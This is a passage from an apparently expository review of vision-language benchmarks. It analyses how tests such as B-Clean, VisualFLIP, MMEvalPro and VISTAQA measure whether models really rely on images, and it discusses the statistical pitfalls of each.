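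The pattern of removals suggests that B-Clean eliminated many shortcuts that models share. If the three models' successes without images had been unrelated, about 219 MicroVQA questions would have survived B-Clean, and 240 did. The same calculation predicts 251 survivors on MMMU-Pro, but 428 questions survived. The models therefore tended to answer the same MMMU-Pro questions correctly, as they would if the wording of certain questions revealed the answer. On MicroVQA, the models mostly succeeded on different questions, which looks more like a mixture of luck and individual priors.

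GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. This doesn't show that the model is worse than chance at reading images, because B-Clean keeps only questions that every model got wrong without the image, and the models' priors are usually wrong on those questions. A model that always repeated its image-free answer would score zero on the cleaned set, even if it had scored 60% on the full one. The 20% baseline is therefore wrong for a model that falls back on its priors.

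Cleaning also removes many questions on which the image seems to have helped. GPT-5.1 got about 641 of the 1,042 questions right with images, but B-Clean kept only 37 of those and removed the other 604. GPT-5.1 had answered at most 456 of the 604 correctly without the image, so it got at least 148 right only when the image was present. B-Clean removed them because one of the Gemini models had been right without the image. Some of the 148 will be lucky answers, since the models' answers vary from run to run, but they outnumber the 37 that B-Clean kept by four to one.

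The researchers warn that some questions answerable from text may remain, that the cleaned scores aren't absolute measures, and that they shouldn't be compared with scores of models left out of the cleaning. They recommend B-Clean only for ranking the models that took part. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on two benchmarks, but on the cleaned MMMU-Pro they are only about five questions apart, so even their ranking there is uncertain. The more reliable finding is that GPT-5.1's eight-point lead on that benchmark vanished. A better filter would ask each question many times without the image and remove only those that a model answers correctly more often than expected by chance.

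### Weakening the image instead of removing it

Removing an image entirely can't show how much of it a model needs. Lan and colleagues instead blacked out part of each photograph. With three quarters of the area covered, Qwen3-VL-32B still scored 81% on POPE, compared with 96% with intact photographs and 50% with no photograph. A rough view of a scene is evidently enough to answer many of the questions, since a kitchen, for example, probably contains a sink even if the sink is hidden.

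They then took photographs that contained the object and blacked out only the object. Qwen3-VL-32B still answered "yes" 90% of the time, down from 96%. Covering a whole rectangle around the object lowered this to 74%. The exact mask had left a clue, since a black patch in the shape of a baseball glove still looks like a baseball glove. In the hardest version, an image generator replaced the object with something unrelated. "Yes" was now always wrong, but the six models tested still gave that answer 27% to 63% of the time.

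These models use the image, since their accuracy on POPE drops to chance without it. But they often fail to check the particular object the question asks about.

### Swapping in the wrong image

Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared real images with blank ones and with images from other questions in the same benchmark. They tested three versions of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 100 questions from each of four medical benchmarks. One version had no medical training. The other two were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded each correct answer, one on text-only questions and the other on questions with images.

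| Version | Accuracy with real image | Loss with blank image (points) | Loss with swapped image (points) | Answers that changed after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No medical training | 56.5% | 13.0 | 12.7 | 48.2% |
| Trained on text | 56.2% | 11.5 | 10.5 | 50.0% |
| Trained on images and text | 58.8% | 12.5 | 10.0 | 39.8% |

The version trained with images was the most accurate and changed its answers least when the image changed. Zafar and colleagues conclude that this kind of training improves accuracy while weakening the link to the image, and that 60.2% of this version's answers make no use of the image. The second claim goes too far, because a model that uses the image should sometimes give the same answer twice, such as when the question is whether the liver looks normal and both the original and the replacement show normal livers.

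A drop in changed answers can even be an improvement. On VQA-RAD, the version trained with images changed 29 of its 100 answers after the swap, compared with 43 for the untrained version, but it lost 17 points of accuracy, compared with nine. At least 17 of its 29 changes must therefore have gone from right to wrong, and at most six from wrong to right. So when it changed an answer, it was usually because it had lost an image that was helping. The untrained version may have changed more answers simply because it was less consistent.

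The evidence is stronger on PMC-VQA, the benchmark whose training questions were used to train this version. It scored 57% with real images, seven points higher than the untrained version, and 48% with blank images, 19 points higher. Most of what it gained on this benchmark was apparently an ability to answer without the image.

The study's most striking result has the weakest support. On PathVQA, a set of questions about tissue samples, the version trained on text scored 65% with the wrong images and 56% with the right ones. With only 100 questions, the plausible range for the difference runs from 21 points worse with the right images to five points better, so there may be no effect. Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, a summary for general readers, nevertheless says the lower score arose because the actual image had become a distraction.

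Testing the same model with blank images and with swapped images can also lead to opposite conclusions. Ahmed and colleagues showed this by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different mixtures of examples, some of which taught it to decline to answer when the image was blank or wrong. The table shows how often each version answered as if it had the right image.

| Training examples | Mirages on blank images | Mirages on wrong images of the same kind | Accuracy on real images |
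|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 49.0% |
| Real images only | 100% | 93.6% | 56.2% |
| Real and blank images | 0% | 91.6% | 59.0% |
| Real, blank and both kinds of wrong image | 0% | 17.0% | 51.8% |

The third version declined to answer every time the image was blank, so it would pass a removal test, but it nearly always answered when given someone else's X-ray. Ordinary training on real images made mirages far more common while raising accuracy by seven points, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have recorded an improvement. The last version was much more reliable with wrong images, but it also refused to answer 22% of questions whose image was fine, up from 1.6%.

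### Success without the image doesn't show that the model ignored it

Suppose a benchmark question asks whether a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung, and most X-rays in the benchmark don't. A radiologist who had to answer without seeing the X-ray would say no and would usually be right. With the X-ray, the same radiologist would examine it and usually still say no, but that answer would be based on the X-ray. A removal test measures what a model can do without the image, which isn't necessarily what it does when it has one.

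The Stanford team accepts this point. They say they don't claim that models never use images or that every high score is invalid, and they describe their account of the mechanism as an inference that still needs testing. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus went further, calling the paper "damning" in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*. The 2026 commentary argues nearly the opposite, that a high mirage score is evidence about the benchmark rather than the model's vision.

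The commentary is closer to what the data support, and some of the best evidence for it comes from B-Clean. All three models failed all 428 remaining MMMU-Pro questions without images. With images, they got 67% to 73% right. Guessing blind a second time would have got perhaps a quarter right, so most of these answers must have depended on the image.

The commentary is less convincing when it predicts that stronger models will answer more and more questions without the image. It cites the jump in mirage rate from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.1, but that rate measures whether a model admits that the image is missing, not whether its answer is correct. In the B-Clean runs, Gemini 3 Pro answered fewer questions without images than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on all three benchmarks.

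Ahmed and colleagues explain why a model might learn to neglect images even though it can use them. Developers train models to assign high probability to the correct answer, and the training loss measures how far they fall short. Let A be the answer, V the image and Q the question. Compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it. The difference between their losses is

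L(text only) − L(best) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

H measures uncertainty about the answer, first given only the question and then given both the question and the image. The difference, I, is the information that the image adds once the question is known. If the questions alone nearly determine the answers, I is close to zero, and training barely favours a model that uses the image. Ordinary training data also contain no examples with missing images, so the model isn't taught to decline when an image is absent. This shows that training allows a model to neglect images, but not how often a trained model neglects an image that it has.

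In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked inside two open models for signs that they were ignoring images they had been given. They suspect that mirages come in two kinds. The model either answers from the wording alone or forms something like an internal picture of an image that isn't there and answers from that. Cleaning up a benchmark's wording would help only with the first kind.

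To test this, Ben-Levi and colleagues needed examples of neglect, but they acknowledge that no one can identify these from a model's output. They instead labelled a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer, in similar words, with and without the image. The radiologist who looks and still says no could also get this label. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations predicted the label with 57% to 75% accuracy on individual benchmarks, where guessing would give 50%. Classifiers that used the difference between activations with and without the image did much better, reaching 97% in one case. But the label itself depends on how much the two responses differ, so much of that accuracy may come from how the label is defined. The researchers present the two kinds of mirage as a hypothesis, and say that confirming it would require altering the activations and seeing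 whether the answers change.

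## Linked questions and altered images: MMEvalPro and VisualFLIP

Group scoring links several items and gives credit only when a model gets all of them right. It tests more closely whether a particular answer depended on something in the image, which removing the image can't show. Some groups contain several questions about one image, to check that the model knows what the main answer requires. Others pair one question with two similar images, to check that the answer changes when it should.

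### From clip art to photographs

*Yin and Yang* (Zhang, Goyal and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first balanced pairs of images, using clip-art scenes. A program given only the questions could correctly answer 79% of the yes/no questions in the original collection. The researchers asked crowd workers to change each scene as little as possible so that the correct answer reversed. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into open sky. A program that doesn't use the scene gives the same answer both times, so it never gets a whole pair right. The researchers' own model, which used the scenes, answered 79% of the original questions correctly but got both answers right on only 10% of pairs. Training it on the balanced scenes raised that to 35%.

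*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) extended the idea to photographs. In the leading benchmark of the time, answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87% on them. Equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers across the benchmark would not have solved the problem. A model could still learn that questions beginning "Is there a clock" nearly always have the answer "yes", so each question needed its own pair of images.

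Photographs are harder to alter than clip art, so for each question, workers looked through 24 similar photographs for one where it still made sense but had a different answer. They found none for 22% of questions. For example, few photographs show bananas that aren't yellow.

One model trained on the original benchmark scored about 50% on the balanced version but got both answers right on only 13.5% of pairs. If its two answers had been unrelated, it would have got about 25% of pairs right. It did worse because it gave the same answer to both images 59.9% of the time. Even the 13.5% may overstate its ability, because on about 9% of questions, a fresh group of workers gave an answer for the new photograph that matched the answer for the old one. If the count includes these pairs, the model could get both right by repeating one answer.

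### Asking what an answer requires

Other researchers kept the image and changed the question. In *SQuINTing at VQA Models*, Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues (2020) give the example of a model that correctly says a banana is ripe enough to eat, then says the bananas in the picture are mostly green. They collected simple questions about what the image shows and linked them to harder questions that seemed to depend on them. When models answered a harder question correctly, they failed the linked simple question 28% of the time.

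Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *MMEVALPRO* this way. They took 2,138 multiple-choice questions from the benchmarks MMMU (college subjects), ScienceQA (school science) and MathVista (mathematics with figures). Graduate students added two questions to each, one about what the image shows and one about the knowledge needed to solve the problem. Genuine Accuracy is the share of these triplets in which a model answers all three questions correctly.

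MMEvalPro addresses the concern that models can calculate an angle without being able to identify it in the figure. In the example printed in full, two lines bisect angles B and C of a triangle and meet at O. Angle A is 110°, and the question asks for angle BOC. Angles B and C add up to 70°, so their halves add up to 35°, which leaves 145° for BOC. GPT-4o got this right using the formula 90° + A/2. It then said that the figure contained five triangles, when there are two, because it counted triangles that would need a line from A to O. When asked for the general relation between the two angles, it chose 180° − A/2, which contradicts the formula it had just used.

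The second mistake is more revealing than the first. Miscounting the triangles doesn't undermine the answer, because the wording of the original question supplies everything needed to calculate the angle. But choosing the wrong formula suggests that GPT-4o had not reliably learned the rule.

The table gives averages over the three source benchmarks. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

| | Original questions | All three questions right |
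|---|---|---|
| Graduate students | 72.7% | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 30.1% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 61.4% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o without images | 53.0% | 8.1% |
| Random guessing | 31.3% | 2.5% |

GPT-4o was eight points behind the students on the original questions, but 33 points behind on the triplets. The images also seemed to help much more on the triplets, where GPT-4o scored nearly four times as high with the images as without them, compared with about 1.2 times as high on the original questions.

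### How much of the fall is arithmetic

Part of the drop would occur even if a model's answers to the three questions were independent. On the ScienceQA triplets, GPT-4o correctly answered 84.1% of the original questions, 77.5% of the perception questions and 75.2% of the knowledge questions. Multiplying these rates gives 49.0%, close to its actual Genuine Accuracy of 49.7%.

If the added questions are prerequisites, a model that gets the original question right should be more likely to get them right. The next table compares accuracy on all the perception questions with accuracy on those whose original question the model answered correctly.

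| Source | GPT-4o, all | GPT-4o, original right | Students, all | Students, original right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 63.1% | 63.3% | 80.7% | 93.6% |
| ScienceQA | 77.5% | 77.2% | 88.1% | 90.0% |
| MathVista | 57.3% | 53.6% | 94.1% | 95.7% |

For GPT-4o, success on the original question made almost no difference, and the knowledge questions show much the same pattern. The students' answers were more closely linked, especially on MMMU. Huang and colleagues interpret the models' failures as a lack of genuine understanding. These figures fit that view, since GPT-4o's correct answers don't seem to have come from the steps that people use. But the figures would also fit if many of the added questions weren't needed to answer the original. The link between ratings and cue questions in MM-OCEAN was similarly weak, and either explanation could apply there too.

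Larger groups lower scores further. *TRIAD* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that require text, an image and a sound clip together. It grouped the questions into scenes, averaging 3.8 questions each, in which changing one input changes the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 90.4% of the questions correctly but got every question right in only 71.2% of the scenes. Its errors were scattered across scenes, so this result is close to the figure of about 68% that unrelated errors at the same rate would give (0.904^3.8). People got 95.1% of questions and 91.6% of scenes right, well above the 83% that unrelated errors would give, because their errors fell in a few scenes.

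Group scores can also be too strict for the task. In some benchmarks, a model must match several images with several captions, and the usual score requires it to get every separate comparison right. *Test-Time Matching* (2025) argues that this marks some correct overall matchings as wrong, so it scores the best overall matching instead.

### VisualFLIP: one question, two images

VisualFLIP, published in June 2026, has 1,374 images in 687 pairs. Within each pair, the question stays the same, but a small edit to the image reverses the answer. The edits change a count, a position, a visible property such as a colour or printed value, or a rule such as the axis of a mirror.

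A program generated 515 of the pairs from templates. It stored each scene as a list of objects and their properties, changed one of them, calculated both answers and drew both images. The other 172 pairs started from existing mathematics problems. A language model listed the relevant objects, a person checked the list, and an image generator made the edit, such as changing a weight from 8 kg to 4 kg. Zhu and colleagues had already dropped problems for which replacing the image with noise barely changed a model's answer probabilities.

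Pair accuracy is the share of pairs on which a model gets both images right. The Collapse Rate (CR) measures how often it fails to update its answer:

CR = (pairs with at least one right answer and the same answer twice) ÷ (pairs with at least one right answer)

In one type of question, a model has to count the tiger faces in a cluttered picture. Suppose the original has six and the edited version has seven. The model receives each image in a separate conversation, so it can't compare them.

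| Answers | Pair accuracy | Collapse Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6, then 7 | Correct | Counts as updated |
| 6, then 6 | Wrong | Counts as collapsed |
| 6, then 9 | Wrong | Counts as updated |
| 5, then 5 | Wrong | Left out |

If these were a model's answers on four such pairs, its pair accuracy would be 25% and its CR 33%. CR leaves out the last case because, if a model can't count the faces at all, its answers tell us little about whether it responds to the change. An answer of "9" counts as updated even though it is wrong, so a model can have a low CR without changing its answers correctly.

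### What blind guessing earns

A model that gives the same answer for both images in a reversed pair can be right on at most one of them. Its pair accuracy is therefore zero, and its CR is 100% if it gets any image right. If each image were scored separately, the model could still score up to 50%.

A program that guesses uniformly and independently among k options gets both images right with probability 1/k², which is 25% for two options and 6.25% for four. No method of guessing separately on each image without looking at it can beat 25%, because a program that gives one correct answer with probability q can give the other with probability at most 1 − q, and q(1 − q) is at most 25%.

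Random guessing also produces a surprisingly low CR. The guesser is right at least once with probability (2k − 1)/k², and repeats one of the two correct answers with probability 2/k², so

CR = 2 / (2k − 1)

With four options, this is 29%. GPT-4o's CR was 50.6%, so random guessing would look more responsive to the image than GPT-4o did. CR therefore needs to be read together with pair accuracy, which would be low for random guessing.

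MMEvalPro protects less well against a model that always chooses the same letter, because the correct option may have the same letter in all three questions. Random guessing gets three four-option questions right about 1.6% of the time (1 in 64). The published figure of 2.5% is slightly higher, partly because some questions have fewer options.

### Results for 24 models

Pair accuracy ranged from 7.1% for DeepEyes-7B, a small open model, to 81.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The last column of the table, calculated from the published figures, takes the pairs on which a model got exactly one image right and gives the share on which it gave the same answer for both images.

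| Model | Accuracy per image | Pair accuracy | CR | Repeats when exactly one image is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.5% | 81.2% | 7.3% | 54% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 87.3% | 80.2% | 6.8% | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.4% | 78.6% | 5.8% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5% | 57.2% | 13.1% | 39% |
| GPT-5-mini | 63.0% | 45.3% | 27.6% | 63% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54.8% | 41.6% | 2.9% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 23.3% | 50.6% | 76% |
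| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.7% | 9.2% | 53.0% | 66% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that collapse falls substantially as models improve. Much of that fall follows from the formula, because a model that gets both images right cannot have repeated its answer. When the best models got one image wrong, they repeated their answer to the other image about half the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would produce a repeat a third of the time. The repeats could come from a prior, but a model may also overlook a small edit. In a separate test, collapse became less common as the researchers changed more of the relevant objects, which fits the second explanation.

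Kimi K2.6 has the lowest CR of all 24 models, although it gets fewer than half the pairs right. Cut-off responses may explain this, because a response that runs out of space before giving an answer can't match anything. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that many such responses will make a model's CR too low.

Five of the open models can crop or otherwise manipulate the image while they reason, but this evidently didn't help them much. All were built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and their pair accuracy was 7.1% to 10.6%, compared with 9.2% for the original model.

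The models rank in nearly the same order whether they are scored by pairs or by single images. The balanced design already removes the advantage of always giving the same answer, so per-image accuracy here is a better guide to competence than accuracy on an ordinary benchmark. Pair accuracy gives a more realistic estimate of how competent the models are. GPT-4o's 46.9% accuracy on single images suggests partial competence, but it solved fewer than a quarter of the pairs.

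#### Both images in one conversation

Zhu and colleagues also asked some models a question about the original image, then asked the same question about the edited image in the same conversation. They measured how often the second answer repeated the first.

| Model | Pair accuracy, separate → same conversation | CR, separate | Repeats, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% → 76.6% | 10.1% | 11.4% |
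| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.2% → 69.1% | 7.3% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 80.2% → 49.3% | 6.8% | 39.2% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 59.7% → 21.3% | 10.2% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 23.3% → 31.0% | 50.6% | 13.2% |

Qwen3.6-Plus and GLM-5V-Turbo often repeated their first answer to the second question. They could usually answer the second question when it was asked alone, so they seem to have relied on their earlier answer instead of the evidence. Someone who uploads a corrected chart mid-conversation could easily run into this problem.

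GPT-4o, by contrast, repeated itself less and solved more pairs. The repeated question may have served as a hint that the answer had changed, which would make guessing easier. On a yes/no question, a program that always reverses its first answer would get half the pairs right without using either image.

The two repeat rates use different denominators, so they can only be compared roughly. Some of the fall in pair accuracy may also come from shorter responses, since the published settings limit responses to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) for separate questions and 1,024 for at least some of the conversations.

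### When a prerequisite isn't one

A failed prerequisite is good evidence against an answer only if the answer depends on it. One MMEvalPro triplet shows a map and asks for the capital of Iowa. Its perception question, worded "Who is the color of the image?", asks about the image's colour. Its knowledge question asks which country the map shows. A model that knows the capital is Des Moines but picks the wrong colour fails the triplet, although the colour has nothing to do with the capital.

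This triplet also shows what Genuine Accuracy can miss. Huang and colleagues found that 43% of the original ScienceQA questions don't need the image. Adding a question about the image makes a text-only model fail the triplet, but a model that can see may still answer the original question from memory and pass. The joint score then shows that the model can read the image and answer the original question, but not that it used the image to answer it.

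Selvaraju and colleagues partly checked their own linked questions. Without the image, workers could answer 89% of the harder questions when they saw the simple questions and their answers, compared with 52% when they didn't. So the simple questions usually supplied enough information. The researchers didn't test whether that information was necessary, because workers would have had to think of every other way to reach the answer. But counting a failed prerequisite against a correct answer assumes that the prerequisite was necessary.

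### When an edit changes too much

Reversed pairs avoid this problem because the edited detail determines the answer. But an image generator may alter other parts of the picture. In *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) made 60 pairs in which an edit changes whether an action, such as crossing at a traffic light, is safe. In 46 of the pairs, the images also differed outside the intended region.

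Stray changes to an image are most serious when a question has only two options, because a model that switches its answer for any reason must give the other one. They can't affect the three quarters of VisualFLIP's pairs that a program generated from templates. Zhu and colleagues relied on manual inspection for the rest.

VisualFLIP also tests whether models react to edits in general, by making edits of the same size in irrelevant parts of the image. Qwen3.6-Plus changed its answer after 96% of the relevant edits and 2% of the irrelevant ones, which is close to ideal. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 81% and 40%. Its answers are unstable, so some of its changes after relevant edits probably had nothing to do with the evidence.

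Other researchers have found ways to control for traces of editing. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) also passes the unedited photographs through the image generator, so that both kinds of image carry its traces. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) has an editing program reproduce each image without removing anything, and finds that this shifts models' answers less than removing an object does. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) leaves every pixel unchanged and instead reverses the codes that mark where each part of the image lies. On most left-right questions, the models tested then gave the answer they give for a mirrored image. This method rules out visible artefacts but requires access to the model's internals.

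### Dependence without a citation

Getting a reversed pair right is strong evidence that the answer depends on the edited detail, especially when there are many possible answers. It doesn't show that the model can identify that detail. VisualFLIP asks only for a final answer and tells models not to write out their reasoning, so a model could correctly account for a seventh tiger face in its answer without being able to point to it.

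*Counterfactual Tests* shows that a model's explanation may not match the evidence its answer depends on. It removed single objects, such as a backpack, from thousands of photographs and compared eight open models' answers and explanations before and after. Some explanations never mentioned the missing object even though removing it had greatly shifted the answer probabilities, while others mentioned an object that had made little difference. A model can therefore pass a test of whether its answers depend on visual evidence without showing a human checker what that evidence was. For a person to check the evidence, the model has to mark it in the image.

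## Marking the evidence in the image: VISTAQA and VIGOR

*VISTAQA*, released in May 2026, requires a model to answer a question about an image in its own words and mark the supporting pixels. Researchers call the marked area a mask. A model is very unlikely to succeed by luck here, unlike on MM-OCEAN's multiple-choice location questions.

The benchmark has 1,157 items, each with an image, a question, a reference answer and a reference mask. The images show indoor and outdoor scenes, traffic, robots at work, science diagrams and geometric figures. Language models proposed most of the questions. Annotators then chose the best ones and rewrote others, and a second person checked each complete item. In 314 items (27%), the question is about something the image doesn't show, and the right response is to say so and mark nothing. The other 843 items have at least one mask, and one of them has 57.

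Marking the evidence for an answer is harder than marking the answer itself. *Visual Grounding for Object Questions* (2026) found that the average overlap between existing models' masks and the reference was 52% for answers but 37% for evidence.

### From overlap to a score

The usual measure of overlap between a predicted mask p and a reference mask g is intersection over union:

IoU(p, g) = area inside both masks ÷ area inside at least one of them

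Identical masks score 1 and masks that don't overlap score 0. The measure is fairly strict, since two masks of equal size that share two thirds of their pixels score only 0.5.

Some questions need several masks, such as one for each chair in a count. A matching algorithm then pairs the predicted masks with the reference masks so that the total IoU is as high as possible. The mask score is

S_m = (sum of IoU over the matched pairs) ÷ max(number predicted, number in the reference)

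Suppose the reference has three chairs and a model marks two, with IoUs of 0.9 and 0.6. Its mask score is 1.5/3, or 0.5. Dividing by the larger of the two chair counts lowers the score for both missed chairs and extra ones. If the reference mask is empty, the model scores 1 for marking nothing and 0 for marking anything.

The answer score, S_a, is 1 or 0. A model judge, Qwen2.5-14B, assigns it by comparing the answer with the reference answer. GROVE (Grounded Evidence Evaluation) combines the two scores for each item and averages the results:

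S = √(max(S_a, 0.1) × max(S_m, 0.1))

| Answer | Mask | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Useless | √(1 × 0.1) | 0.316 |
| Wrong | Perfect | √(0.1 × 1) | 0.316 |
| Wrong | Useless | √(0.1 × 0.1) | 0.1 |
| Right | Half overlap (IoU 0.5) | √(1 × 0.5) | 0.707 |

The floor of 0.1 lets a good mask earn some credit even when the answer is wrong. It also gives a model that fails completely on every item a score of 10 out of 100. UGround-7B, the lowest-scoring model in the study, has a GROVE of 11.78, only 1.78 points above complete failure.

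In one published example, four systems correctly answered that some stained-glass windows were circular but marked irrelevant parts of the image, and they scored between 34 and 43. In another, several systems accurately marked the right vehicle but described its position wrongly, and they scored between 27 and 31. A rating-only evaluation would give the first group full marks and the second group zero.

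But GROVE can't distinguish these two kinds of failure, so it isn't a count of supported answers, and subtracting it from a model's accuracy doesn't give the share of unsupported correct answers.

### The most accurate system comes fifth

*VISTAQA* tested nine specialised models built to mark regions and five combined systems. In a combined system, a general multimodal model answers the question and writes a short description of the evidence, and a separate model, SAM 3, draws the mask. The table shows all five combined systems and VRT-RL, the best of the nine specialised models. All figures are out of 100.

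| System | Answer accuracy | Mask score | GROVE | GROVE on the 843 items with a mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking + SAM 3 | 61.02 | 41.98 | 45.53 | 44.65 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B + SAM 3 | 53.15 | 39.91 | 43.30 | 36.81 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B + SAM 3 | 57.65 | 36.02 | 42.72 | 37.63 |
| GPT-5.4 + SAM 3 | 53.50 | 39.26 | 41.50 | 43.28 |
| Gemini 3 + SAM 3 | 62.32 | 34.99 | 39.63 | 33.48 |
| VRT-RL | 36.30 | 24.25 | 29.02 | 32.09 |

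Gemini 3 Flash gives the most correct answers but has the lowest GROVE of the combined systems. All nine specialised models have a lower GROVE than the 34.4 a program would get by always answering "not present" and marking nothing. That program would score 100 on the 314 items with an empty mask and 10 on the rest.

As with MM-OCEAN's three tasks, separate averages can't show whether a model's successes fall on the same items. Suppose two models each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly and draw 50 perfect masks and 50 useless ones. Model A's correct answers and perfect masks fall on the same 50 items, so its GROVE is 55. Model B's never fall on the same item, so every item scores 0.316 and its GROVE is 31.6.

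The team infers from the low GROVE scores that correct answers and accurate masks often fall on different items. Gemini 3's results fit this inference well. About 593 of its 721 correct answers were on items with something to mark, where its mask score was only 13.75, while about 70% of its total mask score came from items with nothing to mark.

The explanation fits the other combined systems less well. The team also published a version of the score that is the product of the two floored scores, without the square root. If Qwen3-VL-4B's answers and masks were unrelated, its published averages imply that this product would be between 23.1 and 26.6. It was 30.6, so the system's correct answers and good masks coincided more often than by chance. Qwen3-VL-32B and the standard GPT-5.4 also scored above their ranges. Their GROVE scores are low mainly because they rarely produced good masks.

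### Whose error is a bad mask?

When a combined system produces a bad mask, the error may come from SAM 3. This model from Meta takes a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and marks every matching object (*SAM 3*, 2025). Evidence often needs a longer description, such as "the mug behind the kettle". The *VISTAQA* team used SAM 3 to help make some of the reference masks and found that it often failed to isolate a particular object from a text description. Annotators corrected those masks, but nobody corrected the ones SAM 3 drew for the systems under test.

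SAM 3 can also return nothing when the object is plainly there. It scores each candidate object, then multiplies each score by a single estimate of whether the concept appears anywhere in the image. If that estimate is low, SAM 3 rejects every candidate. In *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026) tested the model on images that all contained transparent objects. SAM 3 accepted at least one candidate in 93% of the images with the prompt "glass", but in 1% with "see-through object". Yet an internal map that SAM 3 computes before applying the estimate located the objects almost equally well for both prompts, with IoUs of 0.88 and 0.84. An empty mask may therefore result from the wording of the prompt.

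This matters most for Gemini 3, whose mask score is 92.04 on the 314 items with an empty reference mask and 13.75 on the rest. The published scores suggest that the high figure does not reflect skill at recognising when something is absent. On the 314 items, answer and mask scores can each be only 0 or 1, so the three published averages determine how often the model got both right on the same item.

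| System (with SAM 3) | Recognised that the object was absent | Marked nothing | Marked nothing after recognising the absence | Marked nothing after missing the absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 128 | 289 | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 175 | 222 | 90% | 47% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 194 | 175 | 73% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 123 | 211 | 81% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79 | 175 | 78% | 48% |

The other four systems left the mask empty much more often when their answers recognised that the object was absent. Gemini's system left it empty about nine times in ten, whether or not its answer recognised this. On 172 items, it failed to say that the object was missing but still got full marks for its empty mask.

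The simplest explanation is that Gemini's system usually returned no mask, whatever the question. This would also explain why it scored 13.75 on the other items. GLaMM-7B, an older specialised model, scored 18.62 on those items while answering fewer than 2% of the questions correctly. The published figures can't show whether Gemini left the description out or wrote descriptions that SAM 3 rejected. Reading the descriptions would help settle this, as would asking people to draw masks from them.

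Models that point without a separate segmenter can have a similar problem. *ConFoThinking* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studied cases in which Qwen3-VL-8B answered wrongly and gave coordinates for a box that almost completely missed the target. In the model's middle layers, attention (explained below) was stronger on the correct region than on the boxed one. The boxed region received more attention only in the late layers, which produce the coordinates. A bad pointer is therefore weak evidence that a model missed the relevant part of the image, whether the error comes from a segmenter or from the model's own coordinates.

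### What the robustness checks cover

To validate its judge, *VISTAQA* compared the judge's verdicts with human ones on 250 responses. Agreement was 0.84 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The sample had roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the judge and the humans disagreed on about 8% of responses. GPT-5.4 did only slightly better as a judge, at 0.86, while exact string matching scored 0.

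The ranking of the 14 systems was also stable. It was identical with floors of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and with two other ways of combining the answer and mask scores. Across repeated resamples of the benchmark items, the average rank correlation with the original order was 0.99. The scores themselves are much less stable. Lowering the floor from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces GPT-5.4 Thinking's score from 45.53 to 35.86 and Gemini 3's from 39.63 to 25.49.

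None of these checks changes the masks, so a weakness in SAM 3 would remain in all of them. They also keep the share of items with an empty mask at about 27%, a share the team chose. On the 843 items with something to mark, the standard GPT-5.4 rises from fourth to second, overtaking both Qwen models. The ranking therefore depends partly on how much weight the benchmark gives to recognising absent objects.

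### VIGOR: reading the evidence from inside a model

*VIGOR* (Chen, Li and Peng, November 2026) estimates from a model's internal activity which part of the image it associates with each word. This avoids the problem of bad pointers because the model isn't asked to point.

Multimodal models usually divide an image into patches. When a model processes a word, it assigns each patch a weight, called attention, that controls how much the patch's information contributes to the next step. It does this in successive layers, each with several "heads" that work in parallel.

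VIGOR has 1,000 images and 31,433 masks covering 3,011 visual concepts. GPT-5.4 wrote a caption for each image that was meant to mention all its annotated concepts. Chen and colleagues gave each model the image with this caption. For each concept c, they then averaged the attention from the concept's words to each patch x:

E_c(x) = average of α(t → x) over all layers, all heads and all words t that name c

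Here α(t → x) is the attention weight from word t to patch x. The result is a heat map for each concept. If the caption mentions a belt, the heat map for "belt" should be brightest on the belt.

Chen and colleagues compare the heat maps with the masks in two ways. Pointing accuracy is the share of concepts for which the hottest pixel lies inside the mask. Average precision (AP) ranks all the pixels by heat and measures how consistently those inside the mask rank above those outside it. A random heat map has an AP roughly equal to the share of the image that the mask covers, so large masks are easier to match by chance.

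They tested 26 open models. InternVL3.5-14B had the highest overall AP, at 31.2, compared with 5.8 for random heat maps. The highest pointing accuracy was 38.7%, so even the best model on that measure usually had its hottest pixel outside the mask. The table gives InternVL3.5-14B's AP for each kind of concept. The last column corrects for chance as in the Mirage study, so random heat maps would score 0% and perfect ones 100%.

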